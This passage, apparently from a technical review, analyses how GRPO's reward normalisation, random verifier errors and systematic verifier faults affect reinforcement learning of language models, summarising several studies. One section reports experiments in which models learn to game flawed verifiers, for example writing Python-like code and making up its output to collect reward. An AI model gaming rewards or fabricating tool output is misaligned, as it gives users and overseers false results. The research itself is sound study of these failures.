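This bias exists only among mixed groups. Averaged over all groups, including unanimous ones, the group mean is correct and Dr. GRPO's update points along ∇p.

### When normalisation magnifies noise

A learned reward model rarely gives responses identical scores, so even a group of equally good responses produces an update. Suppose the reward model's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on every prompt. The true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 2 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, where the responses are nearly equally good. The rewards then have standard deviations of about 2.06 on the first prompt and 0.51 on the second.

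GRPO divides the advantages in each group by their standard deviation, which gives both groups a standard deviation of 1. Without this division, the second group's advantages would be about a quarter of the size of the first's. After the division, the error component has a standard deviation of 0.24 in the first group and 0.98 in the second, so the second group's advantages are almost entirely noise.

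In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this argument and test it by removing the division. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 chat prompts with scores from a reward model. Without the division, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o judges the responses, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. On a creative-writing benchmark it rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

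A repeat of the comparison used two rewards that combined quality with diversity. Removing the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5.3 points with the first reward and 3.5 points with the second. It raised the creative-writing score by 6.6 points with the first reward but lowered it by 0.9 points with the second.

In maths, where the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the division made little difference. Li and colleagues attribute this to the absence of noise in such rewards, which means that all the variation within a group is real. The result also suggests that GRPO's reweighting of easy and hard prompts had little effect on accuracy there. The chat results fit the noise explanation but do not rule out others, because the experiments did not vary the amount of noise, and removing the division changes the size of the updates as well as the weighting of prompts.

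### Low spread and regularisation

Leaving small reward differences small has a drawback when the objective includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, because these terms don't shrink with the rewards. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, sorted prompts by the variance of their rewards and measured the gradients. The reward's contribution grew with the variance, while that of the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. On low-variance prompts, the KL and entropy terms dominated the update. They argue that this pushes a model towards stock reasoning that varies between attempts but hardly depends on the problem.

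One experiment tested the importance of reward variance in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Four runs each updated a 3-billion-parameter model on a different quarter of the prompts at each step, with the quarters ranked by reward variance. Training on the highest-variance quarter produced a success rate of 21.1%, and training on the next produced 19.5%. The lower two quarters produced 10.7% and 11.0%.

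In another Sokoban experiment, dropping low-variance prompts raised the success rate from 12.9% to 23.6%, although on average only 3.2 of every 8 prompts remained. Keeping every prompt but dropping the responses with middling rewards raised the rate only to 16.8%. Across four tasks, filtering prompts raised the average best success rate by 3.7 points with GRPO and 0.8 points with Dr. GRPO. The identity would predict a smaller gain for Dr. GRPO, since its updates already shrink faster as σ falls.

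Reward variance is a poor basis for filtering prompts when the variance comes from chance. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses slippery ice, the benefit of filtering disappeared once the randomness of the agent's movements reached 80%. In one FrozenLake setting, all prompts had similar variance, so filtering mostly discarded useful data and lowered GRPO's success rate by 5 points.

### Damage to probability forecasts

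The division can change which behaviour earns the highest expected advantage when the agent reports probabilities. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome's reported probability and its actual value, 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so an agent rewarded with the negative of the score does best on average by reporting its true beliefs.

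Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's reports in a group vary slightly around 80%. The same outcome determines the reward for every report. The reward for a report of p is −2(1 − p)² if the event happens and −2p² if it doesn't. Near p = 0.8, the second reward changes four times as fast as the first, so the standard deviation of the rewards is four times as large when the event doesn't happen. GRPO divides the rewards by this standard deviation, so it scales them down four times as much in that case.

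Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove that in large groups this has the same effect as changing the outcome probabilities. GRPO pushes the reports towards a target in which each outcome's weight is

(true probability of the outcome) / (standard deviation of the rewards if it happens)

apart from a small constant in the denominator. In the example, the weights are 0.8/1 and 0.2/4, so the target is 0.8/0.85, or 94%. Once the reports reach 94%, the same calculation gives a target of 98%, so the model keeps growing more confident. Subtracting the mean without dividing leaves the target at 80%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

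Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a language model with 106 billion parameters, to search news articles and forecast events. They ran GRPO with and without the division and tested each version on 797 question-date pairs, with four forecasts for each pair. When the reward was the Brier score, the average Brier score was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. When the reward was a logarithmic score, the average Brier score was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it.

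Part of the first gap came from invalid answers, which received the worst possible score. The run with the division produced 121 of them, and the run without it produced 3. But the gap remained among forecasts that were valid in both runs. The two runs did not differ significantly in how often they gave the highest probability to the correct outcome. The division mainly worsened calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities match how often events happen. It made the model overconfident, as in the two-outcome calculation.

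A benchmark that counts only right answers would therefore have missed most of this damage. The damage arises because the outcome is uncertain even with the best possible forecast. A maths problem with a fixed answer and a 0-or-1 reward has no outcome probabilities for the division to distort.

### Adding rewards with different spreads

Designers often reward several things at once, such as a correct answer and a particular format. If they apply GRPO to the sum of these rewards, the one that varies most within the group has the most influence. *DeepSeekMath*'s formula does not account for which reward produced a difference in the sum. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, notes that a high-variance reward can dominate even when the designer gives the others substantial weights.

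In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) train models to use software tools with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Suppose four responses cover every combination of the highest and lowest scores. A correct response then has an advantage of +1.15 in the right format and +0.82 in the wrong one. An incorrect response has −0.82 in the right format and −1.15 in the wrong one. Correctness shifts the advantage by 1.97 and format by only 0.33.

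Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then normalises the sums across the whole batch. Before the last step, the four advantages are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so format counts as much as correctness. This is an improvement only if the designer wanted the two to count equally, because separate normalisation also removes any priority the designer expressed through the rewards' ranges. Designers can instead express priorities by weighting the normalised rewards.

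Normalising each reward separately also preserves information that is lost when the rewards are added first. Suppose that among eight responses, four meet only requirement A, one meets only requirement B, and three meet neither. Under GRPO, the first five all have a total reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.77. GDPO gives more credit for meeting the rarer requirement: before the batch step, the response that meets B gets −1 + 2.65 = 1.65, while those that meet A get 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that normalising first generally keeps such trade-offs between rewards, which adding first generally discards.

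GDPO doesn't always preserve the differences between responses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses have first rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and second rewards of 0, 0 and 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO makes no update. They present this as a case that GDPO handles, but with equal weights the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added, so GDPO makes no update either.

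In tool-use experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached higher correctness and format rewards with GDPO than with GRPO across five runs. GRPO without the division matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to learn the format. On maths problems with a limit on response length, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. Accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, was up to 6.3% higher with GDPO than with GRPO.

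Weighting rewards often fails when one is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues found that the model could keep optimizing the easier reward even when the harder one had a larger weight. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold worked better. For example, a model might get credit for a short answer only if the answer is correct.

Multiplying rewards is another way to avoid mismatched scales, because a constant factor in either reward only rescales the product. Li and colleagues multiplied quality by diversity and got an AlpacaEval win rate of 55.2%, compared with 53.2% when they added the normalised rewards. The two methods did about equally well on creative writing and diversity. But multiplication is sensitive to constants added to either reward. If the quality score is negative, for example, more diversity lowers the product.

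### Why accurate reward models can teach slowly

Developers usually rate reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs that a model ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. A reward model that scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 has perfect accuracy, but the gaps between its scores are 50 times smaller than the true ones. This makes plain policy-gradient updates 50 times smaller too.

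Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. Let V be the variance of the reward model's scores on responses from the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

This applies to both the proxy reward and the true reward. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and that the gradient changes slowly, so it cannot quickly grow large.

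They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher score than all the others and puts the rest in the wrong order. Training quickly raises the probability of the good response, so the order of the rest hardly matters. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each response.

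Multiplying the scores can fix low variance that comes only from the choice of units, so Razin and colleagues put all the reward models in their experiments on a common scale. The remaining differences in variance show how well each model separates the responses the policy is likely to write. A reward model can give very different scores to good and terrible answers yet nearly the same score to everything a particular policy produces.

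For their main experiment they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. They fitted five proxy reward models to different mixtures of data. They also made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. Four of the rewards they compared were:

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
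|---|---|---|
| Proxy fitted to the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66% |
| Proxy fitted to other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with a combined measure of variance and accuracy was 0.94.

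These correlations come from at most seven reward functions, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. In longer runs, the proxies' early lead could disappear, because the true reward levelled off sooner under proxy training than under direct training and sometimes fell.

High reward variance is not enough on its own either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, those gains did not lead to higher true reward. The best of the four reward models differed from one language model to another, so a single ranking cannot be used to pick the best reward model for every policy.

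## Experiments with random reward errors

High reward variance helps training only when it reflects real differences between responses, and random errors add variance unrelated to those differences. Random errors are still the mildest kind of reward fault because, unless they are very frequent, they shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong responses without reversing it.

### How random errors shrink the signal

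With a false-positive rate of f₊ and a false-negative rate of f₋, a wrong response earns f₊ on average and a right one earns 1 − f₋. In terms of the true reward r, which is 0 or 1, this is

E[observed reward] = f₊ + (1 − f₊ − f₋) r = f₊ + J r

where J is Youden's index. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 30% of right ones has a J of 0.6.

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant f₊, so Dr. GRPO's expected update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier but is 60% as large. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change. In a large group, the errors shrink the expected advantage gap between right and wrong responses to 61% of its error-free size on a prompt that the model solves half the time, and to 28% on one that it solves 95% of the time. False negatives keep the standard deviation high on the easier prompt, so GRPO no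 longer magnifies the few real differences.

Researchers had studied random reward errors in deep reinforcement learning before RLVR existed. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) proposed estimators that remain reliable when rewards contain errors. Gupta and Joshi note that J also appears in earlier reinforcement learning work as the determinant of the matrix of flip probabilities.

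### Learning speed and final accuracy

*Rate or Fate?* works out what J implies for the course of training. In its simplest model, each prompt has one right and one wrong response, and p is the probability of the wrong one. The policy controls p through a single parameter z, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The expected update to z is proportional to p(1 − p) times the advantage gap, J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. A small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Together these give

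dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is negative, p rises towards 1, and at J = 0 it has no tendency to move.

*Rate or Fate?* concludes that random errors with a positive J affect the rate of learning but not its final outcome. It estimates that training needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. The slowdown can be greater late in training. Without false negatives, p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², so halving the remaining error takes 41% more total steps. With false negatives, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so halving the remaining error takes twice as many total steps.

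In the equation, if p starts at exactly 1, it stays there however accurate the verifier is, because the model never samples a right response for the reward to reinforce. But the equation treats each prompt separately, while in a real network, training on one prompt can make right responses to another more likely. When a prompt has several right responses, the theory predicts that the one most likely at the start eventually crowds out the others.

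*Rate or Fate?* tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on 10,239 Python problems. It used GRPO with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty, flipped rewards at random, independently for each response, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
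|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change at J = 0 matches the theory, although only one setting had a negative J. Some of the collapse in that setting may have come from the length limit, because training gave a reward of 0 to any response that exceeded it, and a deteriorating model may write longer responses.

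At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. *Rate or Fate?* presents this as support for its late-training result, but that result favours the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse. The equation fits this finding better at the start of training. For a prompt with the starting model's average success rate, it predicts learning 2.3 times as fast with 70% false negatives as with 70% false positives. With 70% false negatives, the verifier gives so few rewards that their standard deviation is small, and GRPO magnifies each one. In groups of eight, many of which contain no reward, the predicted lead in learning speed shrinks to about 25%.

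The experiment could not show whether noisy runs eventually catch up, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this more directly with smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The accuracy gap between noisy and clean training persisted even with much more compute. But the extra compute was used to sample more responses per prompt, which is a weaker test of the theory than running many more steps, because it makes each update less noisy while its expected size is still multiplied by J.

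### Up to half the rewards flipped

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran the most detailed test of error rates and structures. They mainly trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, and ran smaller experiments on Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 374 MBPP problems with three tests each for training and 90 other problems for validation. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the response contained no code block. Training used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, ratio clipping and no KL penalty.

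In the main experiment, each group of responses had a fixed chance of having all its test results flipped between pass and fail, with a new random draw each time a problem came up. The table shows Qwen3 8B's validation reward, averaged over two late checkpoints and three to six runs per setting. The model started at 0.487.

| Chance of a flip | Validation reward | Difference from clean, in points | 95% confidence interval |
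|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The main result is a loss of less than 1 point at error rates up to 20%. But the confidence intervals are several times wider than that, and a loss of almost 3 points at 20% is still plausible. The intervals also cover only variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from having just 90 validation problems. Plesner and colleagues therefore don't claim a general tolerance threshold. The drop at 40% is much clearer.

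The measured effect of reward errors also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. At a 40% error rate, the model's best rate of passing all three tests on the first attempt was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for clean training. With 16 attempts per problem, both solved 89.4%.

At a 50% error rate, J is 0, yet the model's best validation reward during training averaged 0.599, well above its starting point. The errors did not affect the penalty for leaving out the code block, so the model could still improve by learning to finish its answers in the right format. Plesner and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement in the other runs came from formatting.

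The checks on other models and tasks were small. Llama 3.1 8B's best reward was 0.658 with clean training. With noise, it ranged from 0.643 to 0.678 and showed no steady trend, but each noisy setting had only one run. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B improved from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% noise and 60.3% with 30% noise, also with one run per setting.

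### Why flipping a whole group does less harm

Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of distributing errors, each at a 10% error rate. An error could flip one test result for one response, all of one response's results, one test's results for the whole group, or every result in the group. The table gives the best validation reward in each case.

| What one error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
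| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors in single responses lowered scores by 3 to 5 points, while errors shared by the group lowered them by about 1. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain, but the pattern was the same in both models.

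All four kinds of error have the same effect on a response's expected reward, so the difference between them comes from GRPO's normalisation. Flipping a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If A is the correct advantage, a 10% chance of a flip makes the expected advantage 0.9A − 0.1A = 0.8A, whether the prompt is easy or hard.

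Flipping the rewards of individual responses also increases the spread of rewards within the group, so GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation. With 0-or-1 rewards, the expected advantage gap is again 80% of its clean size for a prompt that the model solves half the time, but only about 50% for one that it solves 95% of the time.

Flipping rewards independently can also give different rewards to responses that are all right. If all 16 responses in a group are right, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal and produces no update. With independent flips, 81% of such groups contain at least one response that the verifier wrongly marks down. If there is only one, its advantage is about −3.9. These penalties fall on right responses at random, so they add noise to training without pushing it in a consistent direction, and they become more common as the model improves.

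The same algebra applies to another of the paper's experiments, which varied false positives and false negatives separately. For each group, one random draw decided whether to turn all the passes into fails, and another decided whether to turn all the fails into passes. If only one of these happens, all the rewards in the group become equal and the agent learns nothing about correctness from it. Swapping the two error rates therefore has virtually no effect on the distribution of advantages, so the experiment could not show which kind of error is worse.

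### Why some studies found larger losses

Results from other studies range from almost no loss to collapse, partly because the studies used different models. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems using PPO without a KL penalty. When they flipped the rewards of all responses to 40% of the questions, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flipped rewards. Training failed when they flipped the rewards for 50% of the questions.

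Llama-3.1-8B tolerated far fewer reward errors. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. J is still 0.4 at that rate, so *Rate or Fate?* would predict only slower learning. Lv and colleagues suggest that a strong model's wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them by mistake does limited harm. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that tolerance of noisy rewards depends on how well a model's existing abilities suit the task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama with wrong answer keys, which repeat the same error each time a question recurs.

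Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected flips for single responses to slow training but hardly affect the final result. The Plesner experiments suggest that single-response flips do affect the final result, at least for GRPO, which uses a normalisation that PPO does not.

They also trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended requests, using reward models of different accuracy. Training with a reward model that was 85% accurate gave a net win rate only 4 percentage points higher than training with one that was 75% accurate, but 25 points higher than with one that was 65% accurate. The least accurate model's scores also had about a third of the variance of the most accurate model's scores, so lower accuracy may not be the only cause of the worse result. Unlike deliberate flips, a reward model's errors may depend on what the response contains.

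The largest losses appear in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025). Gupta and Joshi put these losses at 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model and setting. The experiments flipped the rewards for single responses, which is the more harmful kind of error under GRPO. Three features of the training set-up could also have increased the losses.

All runs trained for the same number of passes through the data. At J = 0.6, a noisy run with plain mean-subtracted updates needs about 1.7 times as many steps as a noise-free run to make the same progress. The noisy run is therefore behind when both stop at the same step, even if more training would have closed the gap.

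With a KL penalty, random errors weaken the reward signal but not the penalty, so training settles closer to the starting policy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final success rate is always lower than with clean rewards, though still above the starting rate. *Rate or Fate?* reaches the same conclusion.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the penalty weight β. For a prompt that the starting model solves 20% of the time and a verifier with 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, the formula in *Noise-corrected GRPO* gives a final success rate of 46% with β = 1, compared with 68% for a perfect verifier. With β = 0.1, both rates exceed 99.9%. A weak penalty therefore cannot by itself explain a large drop in success rate.

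Gupta and Joshi trained without ratio clipping, which limits how far a batch of wrong rewards can push the policy. They report that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. Plesner and colleagues show that when errors flip every reward in a group, clipping adds a term to the expected objective that penalises moving outside the clipping range, and that this term grows with the error rate.

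Noise can also damage abilities that the training task does not measure. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained models on maths with random reward errors and with errors tied to the answer's format. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% without noise correction. A theory that models only the probability of a correct answer on each training prompt cannot predict this kind of loss.

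### Correcting for known error rates

If the designer knows both error rates, a simple formula recovers the true reward on average:

corrected reward = (observed reward − f₊) / J

With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, a backward correction changes the reward for a pass to 1.5 and the reward for a fail to −0.17. The average reward is then 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 for right responses and 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0 for wrong ones. The correction's weakness is that dividing by J magnifies chance variation when the verifier is poor. At J = 0.1, the difference between the rewards for a pass and a fail grows to 10.

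A forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. For example, if that rate is 0.3, each pass can get a weight of 0.3 and each fail a weight of −0.7. Right responses pass 70% of the time, so their average weight is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, whatever the false-positive rate. If wrong responses pass 10% of the time, their average weight is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, so the expected update moves probability from wrong responses to right ones.

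Neither formula has any effect if the designer applies it to the rewards before GRPO's normalisation, which cancels any shift or positive scaling. Gupta and Joshi note that both methods therefore apply the correction afterwards. Even then, when the error rates are the same for every prompt, dividing mean-subtracted advantages by J only makes the updates larger without changing their expected direction, which was already right. A correction can do more when error rates differ between prompts, or when a KL penalty would otherwise outweigh the weakened reward.

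The designer also has to estimate the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues measured them on a set of labelled responses. One of their reward models, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones, giving a J of 0.59. With real reward models, their correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 points on code. Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. Both of their corrections beat uncorrected training, and the forward correction was more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2 against 20.4 when the false negatives depended on format, but gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward.

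These methods assume the errors are random. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) broke this assumption by using the model's own wrong answers as the answer key, so the same mistake earned a reward every time. The forward correction failed in this setting even when it used the true error rates.

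## Experiments with systematic reward errors

Unlike random errors, systematic errors can become more or less common as the model learns. How much harm they do depends largely on what else changes in the model's responses at the same time.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues chose a task where a program can always compute the right answer, so they could track the true reward throughout training. In each question, the model must add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, using 64 new questions per step and four responses to each. In each run, they planted a different fault in the verifier. The table shows how often a response to a new question was correct.

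| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No fault | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
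| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting half of OLMo's right answers at random lowered its score by 13.5 points, while rejecting every right answer in a particular format lowered it by only 0.5. The model could learn to avoid the rejected format, but it had no way to avoid the random rejections.

Systematic false positives did more harm. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then received a reward of 1, so GRPO's advantages vanished and accuracy stopped improving.

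When the keyword was "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. When the keyword was "python", it wrote Python-like code, made up the code's output and gave that as its answer.

A group of four responses shows how the second habit can develop. Suppose one response uses code and is wrong, one works through the sum correctly, and two make arithmetic slips. With a perfect verifier, the correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58. If the verifier also rewards any response containing "python", the coded response and the correct one both have an advantage of +1. Early in training, a response without code is right only about one time in five, so a response with code gets about five times as much reward on average. Once nearly every response contains code, the rewards are all equal and training no longer favors careful arithmetic.

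The plateau was partly a loss of reliability. With 16 attempts per question, Qwen's "Certainly" run solved 90.0% of the questions, compared with 91.0% for the clean run and only 4.0% for the "python" run. The gap was larger for OLMo, whose "Certainly" run solved 82.6%, compared with 96.2% for its clean run.

Repeat runs with three random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a shorter experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. All of these experiments used the same arithmetic task.

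### When an accepted error spreads

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the keywords by the kind of response each one accompanies. They define the conditional advantage of a pattern t as

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y)

where the sum runs over S_t, the set of sampled responses that contain the pattern, and A*(y) is the advantage that response y would get from a perfect verifier. If a phrase appears in four responses with true advantages of +1, +1, +1 and −1, its conditional advantage is +0.5. A positive value means that responses with the phrase are better than average.

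To test the idea, they trained 51 OLMo models, each with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of the runs show the main outcomes.

| Rewarded phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
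| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The model trained on "to the result" used the phrase whenever it added a number, and still added correctly. The model trained on "reason step by" repeated the instructions in its prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common at the start, and it faded during training.

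One possible explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the model learns to use the rewarded phrase before it learns to answer correctly. A response with the phrase always earns 1, while any other response earns 1 only if it is right. Using the phrase therefore raises the average reward a lot when the model is right 20% of the time, but very little when it is right 90% of the time. If the phrase is already common, it can spread to most responses before accuracy improves enough to remove this advantage. Results with a less reliable trigger fit this explanation. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy began to fall and then recovered after about step 100. At 50%, training was almost as good as with a perfect verifier.

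The verifier's error rate before training would not have predicted these outcomes. The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at the start, yet one run levelled off and the other collapsed. In another experiment, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This rule accepts fewer wrong answers than a two-sided tolerance, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. The effect of a reward error also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word had no effect.

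In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a general condition under which accepted errors spread. They assume that the verifier accepts every right response and that training follows the exact gradient. Accuracy is then p(1 − q), where p is the probability that the verifier accepts a response and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the reward rises by a third but accuracy falls from 42% to 40%.

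The share q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

s_G, s_H and s_N are the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses, respectively. The term containing q is never negative, and it grows with q if the gradients stay the same, so an increase in accepted errors can lead to further increases. The other term can have either sign. It is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses.

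In the simplest case, there is one response of each kind, each with its own parameter. The condition then becomes −1 + 2q > 0, so an error spreads only if it already makes up more than half of accepted responses. Sharing parameters between responses can change this threshold. Moya and colleagues simulated responses with shared features. An error that started at 30% of accepted responses spread, and accuracy rose and then fell. Accuracy kept rising when the error started at 10% and fell from the beginning when it started at 50%.

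### Why false negatives mostly cause delay

If a verifier's only errors are false negatives, a model must answer correctly and avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejects to earn a reward. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject every answer in English. At first, nearly all the correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misclassified. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than they did with an error-free verifier.

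Some false negatives do lower the final result. OLMo reached only 84.6% when the verifier required the common format instead of rejecting it. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no signal from that part of the data and cannot learn from it. Gupta and Joshi also report a study in which repairing ordinary false negatives in a rule-based checker raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

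### What some correct marks can restore

An engineer can't tell from the training record alone whether training is rewarding errors. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case where every response the verifier accepts is right with one where the same verifier accepts some wrong responses. The prompts, responses, rewards and updates have the same distribution in both cases, so any alarm based only on these records goes off equally often. For the same reason, no correction based only on them is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing right responses. The proof assumes no other information about correctness, such as a mistake that a person finds by reading a response.

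Egashira and colleagues tested how often a training run needs a perfect verifier by switching between it and the flawed one. When they used the perfect verifier on one step in ten, runs that had previously plateaued were only delayed. Runs with the "python" fault still collapsed on this schedule, though slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step.

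In most cases, the model kept using the rewarded pattern even when accuracy recovered, but it combined the pattern with correct arithmetic. The flawed verifier then gave every response the same reward, so all further learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier.

Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted responses and use the correct marks to add an update that makes the known errors less likely. Before applying the update, they remove the part that would change the overall acceptance rate, so any probability the errors lose goes to right responses.

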